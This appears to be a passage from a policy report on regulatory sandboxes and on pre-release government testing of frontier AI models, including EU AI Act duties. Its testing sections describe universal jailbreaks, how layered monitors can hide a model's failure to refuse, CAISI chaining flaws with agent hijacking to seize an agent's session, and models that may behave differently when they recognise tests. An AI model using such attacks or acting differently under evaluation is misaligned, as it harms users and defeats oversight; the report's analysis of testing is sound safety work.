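DSIT also proposed "red lines", rules that no trial could suspend, including safety provisions, consumer protections, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. This is the best idea in the proposal, but one of DSIT's examples shows how hard it would be to apply. British law requires a registered professional to take responsibility for interpreting X-rays and other scans that use radiation, and DSIT suggested a trial in which AI would do this alone. The regulations exist to protect patients, so a red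 line around all safety provisions would rule that trial out. Parliament would have to name the particular rules it wanted to protect. Otherwise, ministers could decide case by case that a safety rule did not count as one.

### From a trial to a permanent change

A successful product can become illegal again when its waiver expires. Even if Doctronic's software proved as safe as ordinary renewals, its patients would lose the service unless the legislature changed the law. Utah's Office can only recommend such a change.

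Under the SANDBOX Act, the director would send Congress an annual list of rules to amend or repeal. A House committee would have ten legislative days to report the resolution on the list, and the House would debate it for two hours. That is very little time if the list is long, although elected members would at least have to vote.

The UK plans to let ministers make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* says this sounds like "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", which are powers that let ministers alter Acts of Parliament. The writer hopes it is one, arguing that a general sandbox power is overdue. The government says the bill "is not about deregulation" and will not undermine consumer protections or workers' rights (quoted in Institute and Faculty of Actuaries,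 2026). Whether this assurance holds depends on how much evidence ministers need before they make a change permanent, and on who checks that evidence.

### Whose risk it is

People who use a product in a waiver sandbox bear risks that the suspended rule was meant to prevent. States license doctors partly because patients cannot easily judge medical competence, and Doctronic's patients cannot easily judge its software either. Critics also fear that waivers amount to deregulation by exception and that well-connected firms will get them first. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group quoted in *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, argued that the SANDBOX Act would let the administration "trade away protections for children and seniors" and do favours for large technology companies.

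Supporters reply that a small, monitored trial is the safest way to find out whether a rule is still needed. The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* emphasises that the federal waivers would be temporary and come with added oversight and reporting. Keeping a rule can hurt people too. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If a doctor's approval is sometimes a formality, patients may gain little from waiting for it.

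This reply is convincing only if the trial can detect harm. Doctronic has to report the bad outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient who ends up in hospital two months after a renewal may never tell the company. The agreement also doesn't require a comparison with similar patients who renewed through their own doctors. Without one, the state couldn't tell whether a hundred reported side effects resulted from the software's decisions or would have happened anyway. The state could learn much more by comparing hospital and pharmacy records for the two groups, with the patients' consent.

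Consent works better for some products than for others. The woman with the blood pressure tablets can refuse the software and see a doctor instead, if one is available. HM Treasury also mentions delivery robots as a possible use of the British powers, and a pedestrian cannot opt out of meeting a robot on the pavement. Where a trial puts bystanders at risk, the regulator has to protect them in other ways, such as speed limits, a small test area and compulsory insurance.

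An end date limits a trial only if the authority can refuse to renew it. The SANDBOX Act allows four renewals of a two-year term, and the director would have to grant each one unless circumstances had materially changed or the firm had broken its agreement and failed to fix the breach. The bill provides for early revocation only if a firm breaks its agreement, so a firm that kept to its terms could be hard to stop even if its product turned out to be harmful. Utah's trial protects users better because it is shorter and the Office can end it for any reason. This gives the firm less certainty, which seems fair when it is being allowed to ignore a safety rule.

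Finally, outsiders need to see the results, because the firm wants to continue and the office that approved the trial has an interest in its success. TechBuzz News (2026) reported that Utah would publish findings on safety, costs and whether patients kept taking their medicine. Under the agreement, Doctronic reports to the Office and shares its benchmarking results with the medical board. The agreement does not require publication, although Utah's public records law may force the release of some documents. A duty to publish error rates and serious incidents before any extension would let independent researchers and patients considering the trial judge the evidence.

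## What sandboxes have been shown to achieve

Supporters say sandboxes help firms raise more money and comply with the law sooner, help regulators write better rules, and reduce harm to users. Researchers have measured the effect on fundraising with some care, but the evidence for the other three effects comes mostly from interviews and individual cases. Success at one does not imply success at another, since a regulator's approval could attract investors to a product that is bad for its customers.

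### Money for firms

The most detailed evidence comes from the British financial sandbox. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) tracks the quarterly fundraising of 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019. The firms came from the sandbox's first five groups, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority had accepted 118 of 375 applicants, but the study excluded firms that had incomplete data or belonged to large companies.

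One study compared firms that had already entered a sandbox with firms that would enter later. Over the two years after entry, firms raised about 15 percent more capital, an estimated $700,000 for an average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about half over the average of 6.1 percent. The effect on the amount raised peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

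The FCA picks firms that it considers genuinely innovative, and these would probably do better than ordinary start-ups even without a sandbox. Comparing early entrants with later ones reduces this problem because the FCA chose both. Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 outsiders by age, industry, location, business status and chief executive's gender, and got almost the same result. But a firm might enter just as its product becomes ready for investors, or put off raising money until the FCA accepts it. The researchers acknowledge that entry is not random. They could not compare accepted firms with rejected ones because the FCA does not name the firms it rejects.

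The 15 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. Firms raised nothing in about 94 percent of quarters, and the researchers added one to every amount so that they could take logarithms of the zeros. Other statistical models also showed a positive effect, but the change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret.

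The gains were larger for young and small firms, and in funding from foreign and first-time investors, who presumably know least about British start-ups. This suggests that the sandbox reassured investors, either because the FCA supervised the firms closely or because it had chosen them.

About 75 percent of sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60 percent of similar firms outside the sandbox. This analysis cannot compare early entrants with later ones in the same way, so the FCA's choice of firms may explain more of the difference. Sandbox firms also obtained more patents after entry, but patents often take years to grant, so the firms had probably applied for some of them before they entered.

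Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five groups and found no significant gain after entry. They paired 38 sandbox firms with high-growth start-ups from the same industries and founding years. The sandbox firms raised money more often than those start-ups, but their rate fell from 19.6 percent of quarters before entry to 16.2 percent afterwards. This suggests that the sandbox attracted or selected promising firms and added little to their prospects.

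The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues' simplest estimate is a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of raising money, give or take about seven points. That range includes the 3.1-point gain that Cornelli and colleagues found. However, Hellmann and colleagues' firms raised money nearly three times as often, so the same proportional gain, about half, would have been almost nine points for them, which is outside the range. A small benefit is quite possible, but a large one looks doubtful.

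Hellmann and colleagues found signs that a firm's entry into the sandbox benefits other firms. Two to three quarters later, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year, more of its competitors raised money. These firms may have copied an approach that the FCA had accepted, or the FCA may have chosen firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

### Faster compliance

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) reviewed 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries. It reported that some firms reached the market sooner, but that some sandboxes prolonged uncertainty about which rules applied. The review used case studies and interviews, which cannot show how long the same firms would have taken without a sandbox.

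Spain's AI pilot ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, reports that 44 projects applied and the government chose 12. The 12 included a credit-risk tool, a facial recognition system, a telephone service for monitoring patients and a system that, like the start-up's CV tool, checks job applications against a vacancy's requirements. Participants received training and advice, adapted their systems and then had their compliance with the AI Act checked. Eleven systems completed the programme, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026).

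The pilot also produced 16 non-binding guides, which the OECD describes as introductions, technical guides to particular requirements and a manual of checklists. While the sandbox was still running, AESIA (2025) published guides from it. Any firm can use them, so they may eventually help far more firms than the sandbox did.

When it closed the pilot, the ministry gave no figures for time or money saved. A proper comparison would have been premature, because the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027. After that, researchers could check whether the participants complied sooner, or with fewer faults, than similar firms that worked alone. The EUSAiR project's pilots could provide a larger group to follow.

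Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run a sandbox for AI projects that use personal data since 2020. An outside evaluation it commissioned, Agenda Kaupang's *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), found that participants rated the sandbox's effect as very high. The evaluators thought participants were unlikely to have gained the same benefits elsewhere. The sandbox gave them legal expertise, critical questions and contact with other projects in the same situation.

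This is encouraging, but people who have just had free advice from a regulator are likely to speak well of it. The evaluators relied on interviews and documents and did not consider cost-effectiveness. They found the effect on non-participants harder to measure, and interviews suggested it could have been greater. They recommended more technical expertise and final reports detailed enough for AI developers to use in their own work.

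The British and French data protection authorities have also run sandboxes. The British sandbox gives priority to particular subjects, and Agenda Kaupang suggested that Norway consider doing the same. Several projects would then face the same problem, which might make the lessons more useful to others.

### Better rules

A Norwegian project with the banking group Eika shows how a sandbox can influence legislation. Datatilsynet used what it learned to advise the finance ministry on changes to the Financial Institutions Act, and the financial regulator used the experience in its own draft. This is good evidence that lawmakers heard about the project, but not that the law improved as a result.

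The World Bank also found early evidence that sandboxes can lead to rule changes. But some policymakers attributed the changes to open discussion between regulators and firms, which can happen without a sandbox. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, cites a 2019 report from a United Nations office and the University of Cambridge, which similarly concluded that regulators can settle most questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. If so, an office that answers firms' questions might achieve much of what a sandbox does at lower cost.

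Allen, a law professor and longstanding critic of sandboxes, adds that regulators learn from an unrepresentative group. Firms whose products already comply do not need to apply, and firms that think the law does not cover them stay away. A regulator may also become a "cheerleader" for the firms it admits. The selection problem is less serious in a supervised sandbox, where the regulator explains the law to firms that want to follow it. It matters much more in a waiver sandbox if the government uses results from a few carefully chosen volunteers to lift a rule for everyone.

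### Harm to users

None of these studies measured whether customers were better off. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the effects on consumers. The FCA reported in its 2017 review, which Allen discusses, that the sandbox had allowed it to build safeguards into new products. Those safeguards may well have worked, but a fair test would compare losses or complaints among customers of similar products inside and outside the sandbox.

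Canada's experience with cryptocurrency trading platforms is less reassuring. Allen cites research by the legal scholar Douglas Sarro, who found that regulators kept using sandbox tools to supervise platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one from traditional finance, or after serious harm to consumers had attracted public attention. This suggests that close contact with firms does not guarantee that a regulator will spot new dangers early. It does not show that the sandbox caused the harm, because the regulators might have been just as slow without one.

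### Capacity, coordination and appeal

Ahern doubts that the EU's AI sandboxes will work well without more support. She is concerned that authorities lack capacity, that countries will interpret the law differently, and that firms will see too little benefit in applying.

A sandbox authority needs people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights. Outside experts can fill some gaps, and Spain involved its data protection agency and its medicines regulator. Norway gave its sandbox separate funding to pay for staff borrowed from other departments. Even so, evaluators found that caseworkers who normally carry out inspections had trouble adapting to an advisory role. Small countries may also have too few applicants to justify their own sandbox, as some did in finance, but the AI Act lets them share one.

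Ahern wants the EU to coordinate national sandboxes so that firms cannot shop around for the easiest, though she does not want a single European sandbox. The Commission has since adopted common criteria and templates, which partly meet this concern. Cross-border trials have struggled before. Allen describes one by an international network of financial regulators that received 38 applications, of which nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Applicants had to satisfy the entry criteria of each country in which they wanted to operate. The EU has made this easier, because participation in one country's AI sandbox counts in all the others.

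Doubts about whether firms will want to join a sandbox are harder to answer. A participant has to show its system, and possibly trade secrets, to an authority that may also deal with its competitors. It gets neither relief from the rules nor a presumption that its product complies. Ahern expects that large firms may prefer to pay for legal advice and follow official standards once these are ready. Private companies also sell testing environments that do not expose a firm's weaknesses to a regulator.

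Spain's pilot drew 44 applications for 12 places, the best evidence so far that firms want to join sandboxes. Small firms often cannot afford specialist lawyers, and free advice may be more useful to them while the standards remain unfinished. But this was one well-publicised pilot, and demand could fall as other sources of help appear. Some have suggested that the EU make sandboxes more attractive by granting a presumption of conformity at the end, but buyers might then trust a product more than its tests justify. It would be better to promise clearly which sandbox tests a notified body will accept without repeating them.

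### What a convincing evaluation would look like

A lottery is the simplest way to separate the effect of a sandbox from the effect of how firms are selected. The authority would reject unqualified applicants, then pick participants at random from the rest. Spain had room for only about a quarter of its applicants, so it could have held a lottery without offering fewer places. Authorities that want to favour small firms or cover several industries could hold a separate draw for each group.

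Twelve participants are far too few for such a trial. Suppose 60 percent of eligible firms would meet the AI Act's requirements within a year on their own, and the sandbox raised that to 75 percent. Researchers would need about 150 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few countries could run a trial that large alone, but 13 sandboxes with 12 participants each could run one together if they used the same measures and had enough other eligible applicants to form a comparison group.

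Some authorities may be unwilling to turn away good applicants, especially as the Act requires them to keep up with demand. They could instead randomly assign firms to start now or in six months, and compare the two groups before the second one starts. That would show whether a sandbox speeds up compliance, though not whether it has lasting effects. A third group could receive only written guidance and access to a helpdesk. If its members did as well as the sandbox participants, the authority could help many more firms with the same staff.

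Independent testers should then examine the systems without knowing which firms had taken part. For the CV tool, they could measure how long the start-up took to prepare its documents and check whether the tool's rankings still disadvantaged people with career breaks. They should also track complaints and serious errors for a year or two after launch. A trial with many users but only a few products could still give a misleading answer, because everyone who uses a product is exposed to the same faults.

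Choosing sandbox firms by lottery cannot show whether a sandbox leads to better rules, because the regulator applies what it learns to all firms. But before the trial starts, the regulator could publish the legal questions it hopes to answer and the results that would change its mind. Outsiders could then check whether the sandbox answered those questions and whether the regulator acted on the results, including any the participating firms disliked.

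## How a government body tests a frontier model before release

A frontier developer that wants a government to test its model signs an agreement with a testing body, rather than applying for a place as a sandbox firm does. The testing body can then examine successive models.

In one of the best-documented cases, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and does tasks on a computer for its user, and for GPT-5, the company's next main model. The testing ran from May to August 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes it from the first access to the final fixes, along with a separate American test of ChatGPT Agent.

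### The agreement

CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which CIO Dive notes build on those partnerships, bring the number of developers to five. NIST says the terms of the older partnerships have changed to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A new government can therefore change what the testers look for without asking the legislature.

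The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified testing and government expertise are the main things a state can add to a company's own testing. For example, a government specialist in biological weapons may recognise a dangerous answer that the developer's staff would consider harmless, but may only be allowed to explain why in a secure room.

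CAISI's five partners in May 2026 did not include the American companies Meta and Nvidia or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counts all four among the developers of frontier models.

### What the testers can see

OpenAI gave the British testers much more access than a customer gets. They had unreleased prototypes of safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. They could also read the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the separate models that monitor conversations for misuse. During some tests OpenAI switched off particular protections, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

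Testers need versions with fewer safeguards for two reasons. First, they cannot tell whether a model could have answered a question it refused, so testing capability requires a model that does not refuse. Second, safeguards come in layers, and a strong layer can hide a weak one. If the model answers a dangerous question but a monitor blocks the reply, a tester who sees only the block will not notice that the model failed to refuse. An attacker who later got past the monitor would receive the answer.

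The testers' success overstates what an outsider could do because, as OpenAI points out, real attackers would have neither the inside information nor an account that cannot be banned. A flaw found this way shows where the defences are weak, but the testers still have to work out how hard it would be to exploit in the finished product.

Anthropic has given similar access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew into a partnership in which both governments' teams could test the company's systems at various stages of development. Early access matters because a developer can easily change a safeguard well before launch but will be reluctant to do so two days beforehand.

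### Which risks, and compared with what

CAISI has tested OpenAI's models for capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and other fields that bear on national security. The British work with OpenAI in 2025 focused on biological misuse. Neither programme would reveal that a model marks down job applicants with career breaks. This division of labour is sensible because market surveillance authorities can deal with hiring tools, while few other bodies know as much about weapons as governments do.

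A score on a dangerous-capability test means little without a comparison. Suppose a new model solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises. If its predecessor solved 55, the new model changes little, but if the predecessor solved 20, defenders may have to prepare quickly. Testers can also compare the model with people to judge whether it could replace experts. If experienced professionals solve 65 of the exercises in a working day, the model can do much of the work for which an attacker would otherwise have to hire scarce experts. If they solve all 100 within an hour, it can't yet replace them, though it could still help beginners. To measure that help, testers can compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only a search engine.

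Comparing models from different companies can also reveal a trend. The UK institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 placed it among the strongest models on cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes as more important the wider pattern that several companies' models seem to be gaining offensive skill at about the same time. If the gains come from general improvements in reasoning and coding, a developer cannot avoid them simply by not training its model to hack.

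Developers also compare their models with risk levels they define in advance. In July 2026 OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. It classed all three as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", because they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but fell short in tests of autonomous attacks. Its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was released on 3 September and reached Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The two releases were eight weeks apart, so a government that takes three months to evaluate a model may finish after its developer has released a more capable one.

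The same overview shows the limits of comparing a model only with its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging whether the remaining cases are tolerable requires knowing how many there were and what the model did in them. All such results also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise tests.

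### A fix before release

The British testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards for many harmful requests. These are more serious than a trick that works once, because anyone who learns the method can reuse it. The team searched by hand and with automated attacks, and tested both individual replies and the whole product.

The institute repeatedly attacked a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened it after each round. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations so the testers could follow up on their findings. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed the product's engineering in response to some and its enforcement of its own rules in response to others. It also retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that sort harmful content from harmless, and corrected settings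 that would have let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation.

ChatGPT Agent came out in July and GPT-5 in August, so OpenAI had been repairing prototypes for about two months before the first release. According to OpenAI, the institute believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to build a universal attack on the full system, and they set off many moderation flags while developing it. An ordinary attacker who set off that many flags would probably have lost their account before finishing.

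This is good evidence that government testing can improve a product before release, but weaker evidence of how much. OpenAI does not date the individual fixes or give a before-and-after measure, such as the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak in May and in August. It also ran other tests of its biological safeguards, including more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, and might have found some of the same faults without the institute. The account is OpenAI's own, and the company has an interest in looking careful, although NIST also says that CAISI's work with the British institute led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

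### A flaw found after release

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent on a different timetable in July 2025. The team used early access to learn how the system worked, but attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. It found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

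CAISI at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time, which is a high rate for an attacker who can choose many targets. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5 percent of the time.

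OpenAI, which hosts the product, fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report. CAISI had advance access but found the working attack only when it returned to the finished product, which shows why testing should continue after launch. CAISI needed specialists in both conventional security and machine learning to find the attack, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search.

### Who gets the report

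The developer receives the detailed findings and decides what to do about them. According to NIST's announcement, CAISI's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for feedback on possible safety improvements, in collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK institute says its own safeguard testing is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Confidential reporting suits the goal of making systems more secure, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers.

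The public learns much less. The American and British institutes published a joint account of testing o1 before OpenAI released it in December 2024. That account, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives findings for each field tested and points to a longer technical report. But when NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, it did not list the models or the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

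Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to publish in blog posts or system cards (the documents on tests and safeguards that accompany a new model). A company has much more reason to describe a fault it fixed in a day than one it decided not to fix. Testers could correct for this at little risk by publishing, some months after each release, how many serious faults they reported and how many remained unrepaired on launch day.

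### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which sets out a more formal version of voluntary testing, limited to cybersecurity. Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to set up the process (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

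The first step is a classified benchmark that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for developing it, in consultation with NIST and White House officials. The three agencies also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public.

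A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". This access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk. Press reports often describe the period as the 30 days before public release, but the partners get the model before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long they can have it to themselves, so a developer that follows the whole procedure could wait well over a month before a general launch.

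The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to strengthen critical infrastructure, and another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The idea is sound because a model that finds security flaws helps whoever gets it first. A hospital that gets the model a few weeks early can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool, but only if it has staff who can make the repairs.

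The order sets no pass mark. It also has no rule for missed deadlines, and in principle does not need one, because the developer may release the model whether or not the government has finished testing. The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause limits only what officials can use that section to justify, and a later section preserves every power that other laws give to federal departments. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked during the 30 days, or whose review dragged on, would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

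### What the government finished and what it kept private

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington to go through the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

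The administration had no plan to publish the framework. It was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The threshold, the list of trusted partners and the confidentiality terms are not public either.

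The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so it requires only part of this secrecy. The benchmark is worth hiding because developers could game the tests, which is also the reason for hiding the British institute's methods, and because the questions might show attackers what the government fears most. These reasons don't justify hiding who gets early access to a powerful hacking tool, or how a company qualifies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A small developer that was not at the meeting can't easily tell whether its next model is likely to be covered.

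### How voluntary testing worked in 2026

The government began intervening in releases before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Officials then worked with the company on its security. Two weeks later they allowed it to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

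Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI confirmed in its system card that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 organisations got access on 26 June. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the general launch followed on 9 July.

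A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official said in the same article, *Scoop* (2026), that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Legally, the official seems to have been right about GPT-5.6, since nobody has pointed to an order that bound OpenAI. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a firm opponent of the administration, calls the system "voluntary" in name only. The think tank can only infer why OpenAI agreed, but the events of that June give its claim some support.

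The review of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest known use of the process since August. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model before its release on 3 September. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he calls the review a "productive process" and says that it was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Neither OpenAI nor the government has said how long the government had the model, what it found, or whether the NSA designated Astra as covered. OpenAI rated the model Critical, which makes designation likely, but the NSA's threshold is separate from OpenAI's rating.

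Companies also have softer reasons to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers that staying out may hurt their chances of winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. These incentives are strongest for large American companies that want federal business, and much weaker for a foreign developer or a small one that publishes its weights and has no federal customers.

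The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. It also warned that as more companies take part, the government holds more sensitive information about models and vulnerabilities, which makes its own systems more attractive to hackers.

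The first of these gaps has already appeared in Britain. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company limited access to selected American organisations. A year earlier it was giving the institute's researchers unreleased configurations and early safeguards to attack. The institute could still test Mythos 5.1 later, but it had lost the chance to get a weak safeguard fixed before anyone used the model. Because the agreement was voluntary, the institute could not insist on testing the model before release.

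## What the law now requires before release

Developers voluntarily submit frontier models to government testers in Britain and the United States, but the European Union, China and three American states impose legal duties. Most of these duties leave the testing to the developer.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The start-up with the CV-ranking tool will have to test it before selling it. Article 9 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act does not set the thresholds, so the start-up has to choose its own until official standards set them.

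Suppose the start-up decides that the tool may shortlist at most 5 percent fewer CVs with a career break than without one. The original version fails because it shortlisted 170 CVs with a break and 230 without, or 26 percent fewer. The repaired version shortlisted 197 and 203, about 3 percent fewer, and passes. Both versions would have passed with a limit of 30 percent. The start-up would have trouble defending that limit because the Act also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. However, nobody has to approve the limit beforehand.

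Besides testing the tool, the start-up must check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and make sure a recruiter can overrule the tool. It must then carry out the conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires "internal control", or self-assessment, for seven of the eight areas of sensitive use listed in the Act, including hiring, education and critical infrastructure.

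No authority sees the results before the tool goes on sale. Employers get instructions that state the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and the data sets. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and its other checks have proved insufficient.

The remaining area is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A provider that has fully applied the official harmonised standards can choose between self-assessment and a notified body. The provider generally has to use a notified body if those standards don't exist yet or it has followed only part of them. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

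A notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for further tests, or run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If the system needs a certificate from this body, the provider may not sell it without one, so an outside body can block the release.

AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the procedure set by that product's law. This often involves a notified body, but the European Union's Omnibus makes clear that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require one. If the product's law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so, but under Article 43 it must also apply standards that cover the AI requirements.

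The duties for the other listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, the same date as those for hiring tools. The duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus gave the late arrival of standards and national authorities as the main reason for these delays. It also lets notified bodies that already work under certain product laws assess AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin, so these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act itself to carry out the assessments once they are compulsory.

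Systems already on the market get an exemption. If the start-up lawfully sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches two days later needs one. The exemption ends if the start-up significantly changes the design, so it has a reason to launch early and then put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

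A system that has passed through conformity assessment must be assessed again after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

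### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building a model with systemic risk.

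The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. No government tester is known to have tested any one model for all of these risks.

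The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework stating which risks it would accept and tests each new model against that framework. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the report does not need the Office's approval.

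The Act does not require outside evaluation of these models. The Code does, but with exceptions, for instance when the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Those exceptions are understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but they make it easier to release a model that only its developer has tested.

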